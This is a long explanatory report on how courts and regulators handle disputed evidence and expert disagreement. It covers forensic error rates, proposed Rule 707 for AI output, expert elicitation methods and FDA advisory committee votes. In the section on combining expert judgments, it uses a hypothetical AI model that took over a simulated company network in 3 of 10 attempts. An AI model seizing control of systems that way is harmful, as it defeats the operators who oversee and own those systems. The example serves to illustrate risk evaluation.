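The official note to the amendment says that judges considering forensic testimony should receive an estimate of the error rate "where possible". *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702* recounts that Eric Lander, who co-chaired a White House review of forensic science, had earlier asked whether the committee could change a comma in the rule as an excuse for a long note on forensic reliability. The committee could not, because its notes may only explain changes to the text.

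### Black-box studies

Lander's review came from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a panel of scientists and engineers. PCAST's *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016) examined methods that compare evidence from a crime with a possible source, such as a bullet with a suspect's gun. It distinguished two requirements, foundational validity and validity as applied. A method has foundational validity if studies have shown it to be repeatable, reproducible and accurate enough for its intended use. It has validity as applied if the examiner in the case is able to use it properly and did so. This second requirement corresponds to Rule 702's requirement that the method be reliably applied.

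Many of these methods depend on an examiner's judgment. PCAST wanted them tested in black-box studies, which are accuracy studies that treat the examiner as part of the test. Researchers give examiners samples of known origin and count the wrong answers.

| Method | Suitable evidence in 2016 | Foundational validity |
|---|---|---|
| DNA from one person or a simple mixture | Clear | Established |
| Fingerprints | Two black-box studies | Established, with a substantial error rate |
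| DNA from complex mixtures | Tests on a narrow range of samples | Supported for three contributors if the person of interest supplied at least 20% |
| Firearms | One black-box study | Not yet established |
| Bite marks | None | Not established |
| Shoeprints matched to a specific shoe | None | Not established |
| Hair compared under a microscope | None | Not established |

In the first fingerprint study, run with the FBI, examiners made 6 false matches in 3,628 conclusive answers about prints from different people, or about 1 in 600, with an upper 95% confidence bound of 1 in 306. In the second, from the Miami-Dade police, examiners made 42 in 995, or about 1 in 24, with an upper bound of 1 in 18. Up to 35 of the 42 may have been clerical errors, and excluding all 35 lowers the upper bound to 1 in 73. But clerical errors can also happen in real cases, so a juror has reason to care about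 the higher error rate.

Many older firearms studies used a "closed set", in which the right gun is always among the choices. An examiner who has matched nine of ten bullets can match the last by elimination. According to PCAST (2017), a follow-up to the report, these studies understated false matches and inconclusive answers by a factor of more than 100. The one suitable study, by the Ames Laboratory in 2014, put the upper bound on the error rate at 1 in 46. Firearms analysis fell short because nobody had reproduced that result, not because of the error rate, whose bound was lower than the 1 in 18 from one of the fingerprint studies.

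For bite marks, PCAST found that examiners could not consistently agree on whether an injury was a human bite. For hair, it cited an FBI study in which DNA testing showed that 11% of the hair pairs examiners had found indistinguishable came from different people. The share of reported matches that are wrong depends on how often suspects really are the source. If 80% of the pairs examined came from the same person and examiners recognised all of those, they must have wrongly matched about half of the rest.

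### Objections and the 2017 reply

The National District Attorneys Association accused the panel of bias in its response (NDAA, 2016). It argued that PCAST wanted independent researchers to run validation studies while several of PCAST's own members had a stake in the outcome. Even if that were true, it would not change the fingerprint figures, which anyone can recalculate from the published counts.

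Forensic practitioners objected more specifically to upper confidence limits. The FBI study's best estimate of the error rate was 1 in 600, so "as high as 1 in 306" makes examiners sound about twice as error-prone. The best estimate alone, however, can make them sound too reliable, because a small study with no errors would give a rate of zero. Jurors could hear both numbers, but neither shows how errors vary between examiners. In the Ames study, five of the 218 examiners made 20 of the 22 false matches. Each examiner compared about ten pairs from different guns, so those five were wrong on about 40% of these pairs, and the other 213 on about 1 in 1,000. The record of the examiner in the case may matter more to a defendant than the average error rate.

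Practitioners also pointed out that many laboratories have a second examiner check identifications, while black-box studies usually measure one person working alone. The FBI study gives this point some support. No two examiners made the same false match, so an independent second examiner would have caught all six. A check is less useful if the second examiner knows the first one's answer. In 2004, the FBI wrongly linked an American lawyer, Brandon Mayfield, to a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings. Other FBI examiners and a court-appointed expert confirmed the match.

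The third objection was that PCAST insisted on one type of study, the black-box study. A committee of fingerprint specialists agreed that these studies were needed but worried that funding them would take money from research into more objective methods. In 2021, the Department of Justice went further and rejected the claim that only black-box studies can establish error rates.

PCAST had replied to the earlier criticism in January 2017. Many forensic organisations had argued that a method could be validated in other ways, but none had identified one that would work for a subjective method. Research showing that every fingerprint is unique does not show that examiners can tell similar prints apart, and neither does long experience, certification or good laboratory practice. Some practitioners compared themselves to doctors, who often treat patients without firm evidence. PCAST answered that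 doctors act with the patient's consent and for the patient's benefit, and that no law requires a doctor's decisions to rest on reliable methods. It accepted part of the fingerprint specialists' argument, agreeing that where black-box studies had already established a method, money would now do more good if spent on objective methods.

The Justice Department had also said the report ignored many suitable studies. PCAST asked for them and considered more than 400 papers cited in 26 responses, most of which it had already reviewed. In December, the department said it had no additional studies to offer.

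Objective methods need testing too. In a New York murder case, two competing DNA programs gave different answers on whether a sample contained a trace (about 1%) of the defendant's DNA. The developer of one program told PCAST that testing was unnecessary because its mathematics could not wrongly implicate anyone. But the calculation relies on assumptions about how DNA profiles behave, which could be wrong. The judge excluded the DNA result for lack of validation.

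### What later studies found

Monson, Smith and Peters published a second large firearms study in 2023, with 173 examiners. The false-match rate was about 0.7% for bullets and 0.9% for cartridge cases. The study largely answers the complaint that there was only one suitable study, though the examiners were volunteers who knew they were being tested.

Fingerprint error rates depend heavily on how difficult the comparison is. Koehler and Liu (2021) gave 125 examiners in China two pairs of very similar prints from different people, and 15.9% of the answers on one pair and 28.1% on the other were false matches. Searches of large databases tend to find such lookalikes, which is how the FBI came to suspect Mayfield. But Hicklin and colleagues (2025) tested US examiners on pairs found by database searches and reported false matches in only about 0.2% of comparisons between different people's prints.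 The two results are compatible if very close lookalikes are uncommon, but an average error rate is then of little use in a case that involves one. A 2023 review by NIST, the US standards institute, again found insufficient scientific support for bite mark analysis.

### How to count "inconclusive"

Examiners can also answer that they cannot tell. The table shows each answer in the 2014 Ames study with its likelihood ratio. A ratio above 1 is evidence that the same gun was used.

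| Examiner's answer | Same gun (1,090 pairs) | Different guns (2,178 pairs) | Likelihood ratio for "same gun" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match | 1,075 | 22 | 98 |
| Inconclusive | 11 | 735 | 1/33 |
| Not a match | 4 | 1,421 | 1/178 |

The false-positive rate for different guns depends on what happens to the 735 inconclusive answers:

- leaving them out gives 22 / 1,443, or 1.5%;
- counting them as correct gives 22 / 2,178, or 1.0%;
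- counting them as errors gives 757 / 2,178, or 34.8%.

PCAST left inconclusive answers out because the evidence that can convict someone is a definite match. Counting them as correct would give a perfect score to an examiner who never committed to an answer. Examiners who know they are being tested could also avoid mistakes by answering "inconclusive" to anything difficult, and they may be less cautious in real cases. But an examiner who answers "inconclusive" has not accused anyone, so 34.8% is a reasonable measure of how often examiners fail to clear the wrong gun but a poor measure of how often they implicate it. Some laboratories make failing to clear a gun more likely by forbidding examiners to rule out one of the same model on the basis of fine marks alone.

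The likelihood ratios avoid the dispute because nobody has to classify an inconclusive answer as right or wrong. In this study, an inconclusive answer was 33 times as likely when the guns were different as when they were the same, so it was good evidence for the defence. Guyll and colleagues (2023) studied 228 examiners comparing cartridge cases and found inconclusive answers about six times as common for different guns as for the same gun. The ratio probably depends on laboratory policy and on how hard the samples are, so a court could not apply the figure of 33 to every case.

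### Output from AI systems

Rule 702 covers an expert who relies on an AI system, but does not clearly cover AI output presented to the jury without an expert. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026) gives the example of a police officer who testifies that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was the culprit. Proposed Rule 707 would apply Rule 702's reliability requirements to such evidence.

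The first draft covered all "machine-generated" evidence, and most people who commented on the term thought it was too broad. The National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that a group of trial lawyers feared the draft would apply to location data and surveillance footage, which courts routinely admit. Others worried that only wealthy litigants could afford the technical experts.

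In May 2026, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules decided not to advance the rule but prepared a narrower draft limited to AI. The draft would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the result. In exceptional cases, other proof could be enough, such as convincing validation tests that show a low error rate. Under the draft note, a court would consider whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances like those of the case, and whether independent evaluators and the other side can access it. If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the court should usually exclude the result unless an expert can describe the system's training and show a low error rate. Like *Daubert*, the draft does not define a low error rate.

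Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version of the rule was more than three years from taking effect. The committee heard from outside specialists in Boston on 15 October. According to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026), they had trouble separating AI-generated conclusions from the ordinary use of software. Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026) reported that by early November officials were moving towards shelving the judiciary's AI evidence project.

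### A test that courts can ban outright

The US military already has its own Rule 707, unrelated to the AI proposal, which bans polygraph evidence from its trials. In *United States v. Scheffer* (1998), an airman who had tested positive for methamphetamine wanted to present a polygraph result that indicated no deception when he denied using drugs. The Supreme Court upheld the ban by eight votes to one. It cited estimates of the polygraph's accuracy that ranged from about 90% to little better than a coin toss, and held that the lack of scientific consensus was a legitimate reason to exclude polygraph evidence. The decision allows such bans but doesn't require them, and New Mexico's courts generally admit polygraph evidence.

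Four of the eight justices in the majority doubted that a total ban on polygraph evidence was wise. They saw a tension between the government's argument that polygraphs were too unreliable for trials and its heavy use of them to screen staff. The argument and the practice are easier to reconcile if a failed screening test leads only to further investigation.

### Admission, weight and the need to decide

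When a judge excludes a test, the trial continues without it, and the party with the burden of proof loses if the remaining evidence is too weak. In a criminal trial the prosecution has that burden, so excluding its forensic evidence makes a wrongful conviction less likely and a wrongful acquittal more likely. A judge can also admit part of the evidence. In *Abruquah v. State* (2023), Maryland's highest court held that the trial court should not have let a firearms examiner testify without qualification that bullets came from the defendant's gun. The examiner could have testified that the marks on the bullets were consistent with that gun.

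A regulator has to decide whether to release a product even if it ignores a doubtful test result, and ignoring the result can be more dangerous than using it. Suppose a regulator will release a product only if the risk of a hazard is below 1%, and estimates that risk at 0.5% before testing. A new test that nobody has fully validated then flags the product. Experts disagree about the test, but all think a flag is between 3 and 10 times as likely for a hazardous product as for a harmless one. The flag therefore raises the estimated risk to between 1.5% and 4.8%, so the regulator should hold the product back. If the regulator excluded the test, as a court might, its estimate would stay at 0.5% and it would release the product.

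The same uncertainty also weakens a clean result as evidence. Suppose the risk before testing is 2%, and the experts think a hazardous product could be anywhere between one-fifth as likely and just as likely as a safe one to test clean. After a clean result, the risk is between 0.4% and 2%, so the result does not establish that the product is below the limit. As with a speed reading close to the legal limit, the outcome depends on which side has the burden of proof.

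## Measuring and combining expert judgments

A regulator who has to decide despite a disputed test needs to know why the experts disagree, because new data can settle only some disagreements. Suppose an AI model took over a simulated company network in 3 of 10 attempts, and one reviewer wants to release the model while another wants to hold it back. The table shows four possible causes of their disagreement.

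| Cause | Example | What would reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Different evidence | Only one reviewer knows that a configuration mistake made the network easier to enter | Sharing what is already known |
| Different readings of one result | They disagree on whether a run that stopped just short of full control counts as a success | Clearer scoring rules and repeated independent readings |
| Different models of the world | One expects real defenders to stop the model and the other does not | New data, if the two views predict different results |
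| Different values | They agree on the risk but not on how bad a harmful release is compared with a delay | No data; someone with authority has to choose |

New data therefore helps most when the reviewers have different models of the world. A trial against a defended network would test their predictions. The trial would help much less if they expected the same results from every feasible test and disagreed only about a catastrophe that has never happened.

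When two reviewers disagree about a release, a regulator can look for the cause by giving both the same file and asking each for a probability of serious harm before asking for a recommendation. If the probabilities match but the recommendations differ, the reviewers disagree about values. If the probabilities differ, the regulator can ask each reviewer what result would change their estimate. If neither can name one, further testing is unlikely to resolve their disagreement.

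### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of cases on which two people give the same verdict. It can be high just because hazards are rare. If two reviewers each flag 8 of the same 100 test results but have no flags in common, they still agree on 84 of the results.

| | Reviewer B flags | Reviewer B clears | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A flags | 3 | 5 | 8 |
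| Reviewer A clears | 5 | 87 | 92 |
| Total | 8 | 92 | 100 |

They agree on 90 of the 100 results. Cohen's kappa corrects this figure for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (*p*_o − *p*_e) / (1 − *p*_e)

Here *p*_o is the observed agreement, 0.90, and *p*_e is the agreement expected if each reviewer flagged 8% of results at random:

*p*_e = 0.08 × 0.08 + 0.92 × 0.92 = 0.853

Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.853) / (1 − 0.853), or 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The low value reflects a real problem, since both reviewers flagged only 3 of the 13 results that either of them flagged. Even if they had never flagged the same result, they would have agreed on 84 of the 100.

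Kappa also depends on how common flags are. If each reviewer had flagged 50 results and they had agreed on 90, kappa would be 0.80. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) gives a real example. Physicians judging whether AI answers were correct agreed on 89.1% of a small model's answers and 82.9% of a larger model's, yet kappa was lower for the small model (0.62 against 0.66). Only 13.6% of the small model's answers were correct, so chance agreement was higher. Publishing the full table of counts avoids the problem, because readers can see how often the reviewers agreed on a hazard.

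### How well graders of AI outputs agree

Human graders of AI outputs often reach only moderate agreement. In *Assessing the Software Security Comprehension of Large Language Models* (2025), two authors graded 237 answers to questions from a security course and 365 answers from another dataset, with kappas of 0.41 and 0.42. Training the graders may not help much. *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (2026) had pairs of experts rate conversations for skill in conflict resolution and project management. After several rounds of practice at applying the same standard, their kappas were still between 0.45 and 0.64.

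An AI rater in the same study agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed with each other, and the researchers then relied on AI raters alone. This agreement makes the AI rater a plausible substitute for a second human rater, but it doesn't show that any of the raters was right. An AI rater that repeats a mistake on every conversation may also do more damage than human raters whose mistakes partly cancel out.

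Automated judges can also disagree. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) compared three of them on answers from models that look up documents before responding. Kappa was 0.66 for one pair of judges and 0.47 and 0.48 for the other two. The judges still showed broadly similar trends when their results were averaged over many answers. Such judges may be good enough for comparing models, but not for a gate that requires 299 clean trials, where a single flag from one judge turns a pass into a failure.

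An overall kappa can hide poor agreement on individual criteria. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) compared three AI judges with a human consensus on replies to users showing signs of psychosis. The judges' overall kappas ranged from 0.56 to 0.75, but their kappas on the seven separate criteria, such as whether the reply validated a delusion, ranged from 0.34 to 1.00. A developer using the weakest judge would want to know which criterion it handled badly.

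### A blinded third reader

When two readers disagree, a third can settle the case, which is called adjudication. The third reader should be blinded, meaning they don't know what the others decided. In the software security study, the senior author reviewed and resolved the discrepancies, so the final grades didn't come from a fresh, blinded reading.

Suppose each reader catches 80% of hazards and clears 95% of harmless cases, and their errors are independent. If a third reader decides the cases on which the first two disagree, the result is the same as a majority vote of all three, which catches about 90% of hazards and clears about 99% of harmless cases. But the first two readers both miss 4% of hazards, and those cases never reach the third reader.

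As in studies that compare two tests, the third reader therefore needs to recheck some of the agreed cases as well as the disputed ones. Mixing the two also keeps that reader from assuming that every case is contentious. The organisers should keep the original readings, because a file with only the final verdicts makes a 2 to 1 decision look unanimous.

### Weighting experts by their record

Verdicts on existing results can be checked by reading them again. Forecasts of a rare harm usually cannot, so someone who combines them has to decide how much to trust each expert. The classical model, developed by the mathematician Roger Cooke, bases this trust on the experts' answers to other questions:

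1. An analyst writes seed questions from the experts' field. The experts do not know the answers, but the analyst knows them or will learn them later.
2. For every seed question and every real question, each expert gives a median and a range, usually the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles.
3. The analyst scores calibration, which Cooke calls statistical accuracy. The score is the probability of seeing a mismatch at least this large if the expert's percentiles were correct.
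4. The analyst scores information, which is higher when the expert's distributions are narrower than a broad background distribution.
5. The analyst multiplies the two scores, drops experts whose calibration is below a cutoff, and sets the others' weights in proportion to the product. The usual cutoff is the one that gives the combined distribution the best score.
6. The analyst takes the weighted average of the remaining experts' distributions for each real question.

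The next table applies these steps to three invented experts and ten seed questions. For a perfectly calibrated expert, about one true value in ten would fall outside the 5% to 95% range on average. The four counts show how many true values fell below the expert's 5th percentile, between the 5th and 50th, between the 50th and 95th, and above the 95th.

| Expert | Where the true values fell | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight |
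|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 4, 5, 0 | 0.68 | 0.5 | 0.34 | 54% |
| B | 1, 5, 2, 2 | 0.19 | 1.5 | 0.29 | 46% |
| C | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 2.0 | 0.004 | 0 |

Expert C gave the narrowest ranges but was wrong on six of the ten questions, and narrow ranges cannot make up for that many errors. Suppose the experts put the probability that a hazard exceeds a safety limit at 2%, 10% and 40%. Equal weighting gives 17%, while the classical model drops the expert who said 40% and gives 5.7%. Dropping that expert could reverse a release decision, so the seed questions need to test the same kind of knowledge as the real question.

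Poor calibration is common. Colson and Cooke found in *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts* that fewer than a third of the experts in 33 studies were statistically accurate. Analysts therefore have a reason to check experts' calibration even if they end up weighting the experts equally.

### Whether performance weights work

Performance weights will look good on the seed questions used to set them, so a fair test needs other questions. The true answers to a study's real questions rarely become known, so Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, set the weights with 80% of each study's seed questions and tested them on the rest. Performance weights had a higher combined score than equal weights in 26 of 33 studies. The probability of this result would be about 1 in 1,000 if the two methods were equally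 good.

The combined score rewards both calibration and narrow distributions, and performance weighting scored higher because its distributions were narrower. They were about twice as informative as those from equal weighting, but their calibration score was only about 75% as high. Colson and Cooke consider this loss of calibration small, because experts' calibration scores often differ by factors of thousands. A regulator mainly worried about outcomes outside the stated range could still reasonably prefer equal weights.

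Other researchers had found a weaker advantage. Robert Clemen removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights and tested them on the removed question. Performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng used the same approach on 28 studies and found a significant advantage. When they later used it on 40 studies, they found no significant advantage.

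Colson and Cooke reply that removing one question at a time is biased against performance weights. In their example, one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of landing heads and another gives it 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, the experts deserve equal weight and the combined forecast is 50%. Removing one tail gives the first expert four times the weight of the second, so the forecast for the missing toss becomes 68% heads, even though it landed tails. Removing a head shifts the forecast toward tails by the same amount.

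The objection to the older method is sound, but when there are ten seed questions, the newer method leaves only two for each trial, too few to measure calibration well. Cooke also has a stake in the result, though he and his colleagues have published data from many of the studies. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) later reported that performance weights improved median predictions by 58% and equal weights by 29%. The average advantage seems real, but it does not hold in every study. In one of the 33 studies, on San Diego, equal weighting scored more than twice as well.

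The method is also fairly demanding, according to Hanea and Nane's *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*. For a new hazard, the hardest part may be finding good seed questions. An analyst could ask AI experts to predict the next model's score on a hacking test, but skill at that might not carry over to predicting how many criminals would use the model.

### Earthquakes at nuclear sites

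In the 1980s, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an industry research body, each estimated earthquake hazards at nuclear power plant sites in the eastern United States. They ranked the sites in roughly the same order, but Livermore's estimates of the average yearly probability of strong shaking were consistently higher, in some cases by orders of magnitude.

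Livermore first traced the gap to different inputs, such as the equations for how shaking weakens with distance, but this did not explain why competent scientists with similar data had chosen such different inputs. According to a National Research Council review, further work at Livermore found that the cause was how each group had obtained its experts' judgments. Allowing for this reduced the gap in average hazard from orders of magnitude to small factors.

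A single expert accounted for part of Livermore's high figures. The US Department of Energy (DOE) needed estimates for its own nuclear facilities and compared Livermore's results with and without "Expert 5", one of the specialists on ground shaking. A critic of including him estimated his effect on the peak acceleration that engineers would use at about 25% to 40%. Expert 5 later changed his model, and other experts narrowed their ranges. At one site in South Carolina, Livermore's preliminary revised results were closer to the old results without him than to those with him, and DOE's working group left him out.

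His change of mind supports that choice. The comparison supports it less, because the revised results were also expert opinion and already included his new model. Without such evidence, dropping an expert because his estimate is extreme would make the panel look more certain than it is.

These disputes led three sponsors, including the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and DOE, to set up the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) in 1993. The committee concluded that many of the worst problems were procedural. In its process, some experts act as evaluators, who weigh all the available data and models instead of defending their own, while others act as proponents, who argue for a particular model.

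In the most widely used form of the process for critical sites, participants identify the relevant data at a first workshop. At a second, proponents defend their models while the evaluators question them. The evaluators then draft a probability distribution and present it at a third workshop. Independent reviewers follow the project throughout and must confirm in writing that the evaluators considered the relevant evidence and justified their choices.

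The final distribution should represent the "center, body, and range" of technically defensible interpretations. Current guidance from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describes the center as the best estimate, the body as the shape of the distribution around it, and the range as its upper and lower limits. Evaluators should exclude a view they find indefensible and document why, instead of giving it a small weight to seem inclusive. But the NRC also warns that people tend to make distributions too narrow, partly because published models may not cover all the possibilities.

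NRC acknowledges that no quantitative test can prove that a distribution has captured the centre, body and range, so confidence in it depends on the process and the reviewers' approval. Seed questions from the classical model could partly check the evaluators' calibration. The classical model has no equivalent of the workshop at which proponents must answer objections, so a large project could use both seed questions and a workshop.

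### Delphi and EFSA's guidance

The Delphi method keeps experts apart to stop senior or forceful people from swaying the others. Each expert answers anonymously, a facilitator sends everyone a summary with the reasons given, and the experts revise their answers over one or more further rounds. EFSA's *Delphi Study on Food Safety Priorities* began by collecting 240 topics from 88 experts in 30 countries, then used two rounds of ratings to narrow them down. Few workshops could include so many people. But a facilitator's summary can leave out details of an argument, and experts may move towards the group's average without learning anything.

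The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) advises the EU on food risks, often where data are scarce. EFSA's *Guidance on expert knowledge elicitation in food and feed safety risk assessment* (2014) covers Delphi, Cooke's method and the Sheffield method. In the Sheffield method, experts first give their judgments privately and then discuss them with a facilitator. They then agree on the probability distribution that a rational, impartial observer would hold after hearing the discussion.

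| Method | Contact between experts | How the views become one distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi | Anonymous, through a facilitator | Calculation from the last round |
| Sheffield | Open discussion | Group agreement |
| Cooke | None needed | Average weighted by performance on seed questions |
| SSHAC | Workshops with challenge and defence | Evaluators' judgment, checked by reviewers |

EFSA's guidance also covers how to document the process so that readers can see what the experts were asked and how the analyst combined their answers. A full elicitation can be too slow for routine work. Sahlin (2024) reports in *Online training courses on Expert Knowledge Elicitation* that EFSA's training now also includes a semi-formal method.

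### What an average loses

Suppose nine experts put the probability of a disaster at 1 in 10,000 and a tenth puts it at 1 in 100. The median is 1 in 10,000, but the mean is about 1 in 900, and the tenth expert accounts for 92% of it. If the limit for release is 1 in 1,000, the product would be released using the median but held back using the mean. Livermore's averages were also high because a few large estimates dominate an arithmetic mean.

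The combined estimate depends on the type of average used. Colson and Cooke point out that the arithmetic mean of 1% and 99% is 50%, the geometric mean is about 10% and the harmonic mean is about 2%. A decision-maker given only these averages would not know that one expert is nearly certain of a disaster and the other nearly certain of safety.

For a single decision with fixed costs, the arithmetic mean may be enough for the cost rule, because expected cost depends only on the average probability. The spread of the experts' estimates matters when the product will be used many times. Suppose half the experts think that an AI model never causes a certain harm, and half think it does so once in every 100 uses. The average rate is 0.5%. A decision-maker who treats this as the true rate will calculate a 99% probability of at least one harm in 1,000 uses. If the two groups' views are given equal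 weight, the probability is 50%, because the harm will almost certainly occur if the second group is right and cannot occur if the first group is right.

The average also doesn't show how useful another test would be. In this example, 299 clean trials would strongly support the view of the experts who think the hazard is absent. If every expert had said 0.5%, the same trials would settle much less. A committee vote loses even more information, since it records only whether each expert was above or below a threshold.

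### Expert elicitation on AI risk

Several recent studies use the IDEA protocol, a modified Delphi method whose name stands for investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate. As *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes it, experts study the risk model, make private estimates, discuss the largest disagreements, and then estimate again. The experts need not reach consensus, and the analysts combine the second set of estimates.

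*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) used the protocol to translate test scores into estimates of risk. Cybersecurity experts saw the hardest task that a hypothetical AI model could solve on Cybench, a set of hacking problems. They then estimated the probability that a criminal group with access to that model would succeed in developing and deploying malware. If experts make these estimates before a real model's score is known, they cannot adjust their interpretation to suit the result. The estimates cover only one step of an attack, and two models that solve the same hardest task may still differ in how much they help a criminal.

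A full risk model requires much more work. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), experts gave four numbers for each estimate, which were the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lay between the limits. One model of ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies had ten risk factors and five levels of AI ability, so each expert had to provide 50 estimates, or 200 numbers, along with reasons. To reduce the load, the researchers skipped factors whose probability was already at least 85% without AI.

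Asking experts separately for their confidence lets analysts put the ranges on a common scale. If an expert gives a best guess of 10%, limits of 5% and 20%, and 60% confidence, an analyst can stretch the limits in proportion to get a rough 90% range of 2.5% to 25%. This corrects for experts who mean different things by "plausible", but not for experts who overstate their confidence. Small biases can also compound. If a risk model multiplies ten factors and experts overestimate each by 20%, the result is about six times too high.

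*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a much larger Delphi study, with 272 experts and three rounds. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant role or three substantial publications, though such experience doesn't guarantee well-calibrated estimates. For each risk, they estimated a probability distribution for the severity of harm over five years under two scenarios, one of which assumed cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk. Using two scenarios separates disagreement about the danger from disagreement about how people will respond to it. All three rounds were completed by 214 experts (79%). If those who left had unusual views, the last round would show more agreement than the original panel had.

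Researchers have also tried replacing the experts with AI. In *Scalable Delphi* (2026), language models play the experts, each with a different persona, and the mediator who summarises their arguments. An analyst can easily rerun such a panel with one piece of evidence changed to see how much that evidence affects the estimate. But if one underlying model plays every expert, the personas may share its mistakes, and their agreement would be weak evidence that the estimate is right. An analyst could measure the panel's calibration by giving it hundreds of seed questions, far more than a human panel would have time to answer, if the answers were not in the model's training data.

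## Committee votes, dissent and overruled advice

Regulators often put a question to a committee, count the votes, and leave the decision to officials who can reject the advice. Few combine their advisers' probabilities with a formula. How much outsiders can later learn about the disagreement depends on what the procedure required people to say or write down.

### How an FDA advisory committee works

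Before deciding on a drug, the FDA can consult an advisory committee of outside experts. Most members are doctors and scientists, and some represent patients, consumers or industry. The FDA decides whether to hold a meeting and writes the questions for the committee. Members read briefing documents, discuss the evidence in public and usually vote, but the FDA does not have to follow the vote.

In its guidance on voting, FDA (2008) recommends avoiding leading questions and double negatives. Members should settle what a question means before voting. They then vote simultaneously, because people who vote in turn may follow those before them. Afterwards, the committee puts each member's name and vote on the public record, and members can explain their votes. The FDA generally rejects secret ballots because it wants to know which expert holds which opinion.

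Committee members can vote the same way for different reasons, even when the question is clear. On 30 April 2026, an FDA advisory committee considered AstraZeneca's breast cancer drug camizestrant. Doctors in the trial had switched patients to the drug when a test found a particular mutation, before scans showed the cancer growing. The FDA asked whether switching this early produced a clinically meaningful benefit, and the committee voted 6 to 3 that it did not. McKenzie reports in *First FDA ODAC meeting without Pazdur highlights conceptual challenges with trial* that members repeatedly raised the lack of a survival benefit, although the trial was too small to detect one reliably. A "no" could therefore mean that a member thought a delay in the cancer's growth was unimportant or that the member wanted survival data first, and only the members' explanations can show which.

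When Robert Califf was FDA commissioner, he wanted advisory committee meetings to focus less on votes. RAPS reports that Peter Stein, then head of the FDA's Office of New Drugs, wanted to keep the votes because a member who votes has to explain why. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Future of Voting for FDA Advisory Committees* describes a small survey in which 87% of 30 participants gave voting the highest rating for importance.

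### How often the FDA follows the vote

Zhang, Schwartz and Ross (2019, *Milbank Quarterly*) examined 376 voting meetings of FDA committees from 2008 to 2015. The FDA's final action differed from the committee's advice in 22% of cases. In 75% of those, the FDA was more restrictive than the committee, for example by refusing a drug the committee had supported. Disagreement was more likely when the committee was split, as measured, according to BioWorld, by the share of members who voted with the majority. This may be because committees split when the evidence is borderline, and officials could then easily take the other side.

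Some of these departures were only delays. The percentages represent 62 decisions that were more restrictive than the committee's advice and 21 that were less restrictive (Brennan, 2019, *When FDA and Advisory Committees Disagree*). Of the 62 more restrictive decisions, 48 concerned new products, and the FDA later approved 29 of those products. In 12 of the 21 less restrictive decisions, the FDA had not taken a safety measure, such as adding a warning, within a year of the committee's advice.

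Whether the FDA or its advisory committees appear stricter can depend on the length of follow-up. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) reports that the FDA's actions matched 262 of 298 votes (88%) by drug committees from 2010 to 2021. The table shows the results for new drugs.

| | One year after the vote | By 30 November 2022 |
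|---|---|---|
| Approved after a favourable vote | 127 of 149 (85%) | 142 of 147 (97%) |
| Not approved after an unfavourable vote | 58 of 66 (88%) | 40 of 60 (67%) |
| Disagreements in which the FDA was stricter | 22 of 30 (73%) | 5 of 25 (20%) |

With one year of follow-up, the FDA looks stricter than its advisers, as it did in Zhang and colleagues' analysis. It looks more lenient with longer follow-up because companies had time to return with more evidence. Among drugs that were eventually approved after an unfavourable vote, the median time from vote to approval was 700 days. Many of these approvals did not overrule the committee, which had voted on earlier data. The FDA rarely asked a committee to vote again, but in six of the eight cases where it did, the committee changed from "no" to "yes".

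In the one-year figures, the FDA and its advisers agreed 86% of the time (kappa 0.69), far more often than chance would produce. But this does not show that the votes influenced the FDA's decisions. Daval and colleagues point out that the advisers may be predicting what the FDA already intended to do, or that the FDA may organise meetings in a way that favours the result it wants.

The FDA also chooses which drugs go to a committee. It held 50 drug committee meetings in 2012 but only 18 in both 2020 and 2021, so the agreement rate now covers fewer cases.

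A committee's advice can also depend on who attends. Chaudhry, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021*, found that half of the voters at 88 meetings were temporary members, whom the FDA had brought in for the particular meeting. At 18 of the 88 meetings, the FDA's action matched the view of either the temporary or the permanent members, but not both. Ties aside, the two groups would have given opposite advice at about one meeting in five.

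### Committees in 2025 and 2026

In 2025, the FDA went against its advisory committees in 3 of 7 decisions, according to a count by the investment bank Jefferies, reported in BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025*. It approved two drugs after unfavourable votes and rejected one after a favourable vote. From 2020 to 2024, it went against them 16% of the time.

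Seven decisions are too few to show a change in policy. If the true rate were still 16%, three or more departures in seven would occur about 9% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for 3 in 7 is about 16% to 75%.

The FDA then held no drug committee meetings for nine months. In September 2025, the head of its drug centre had said he was considering ending meetings about individual drugs, which he found redundant and laborious. Meetings resumed with the camizestrant vote, and by November 2026 the FDA had ruled on at least three products that committees had discussed that year.

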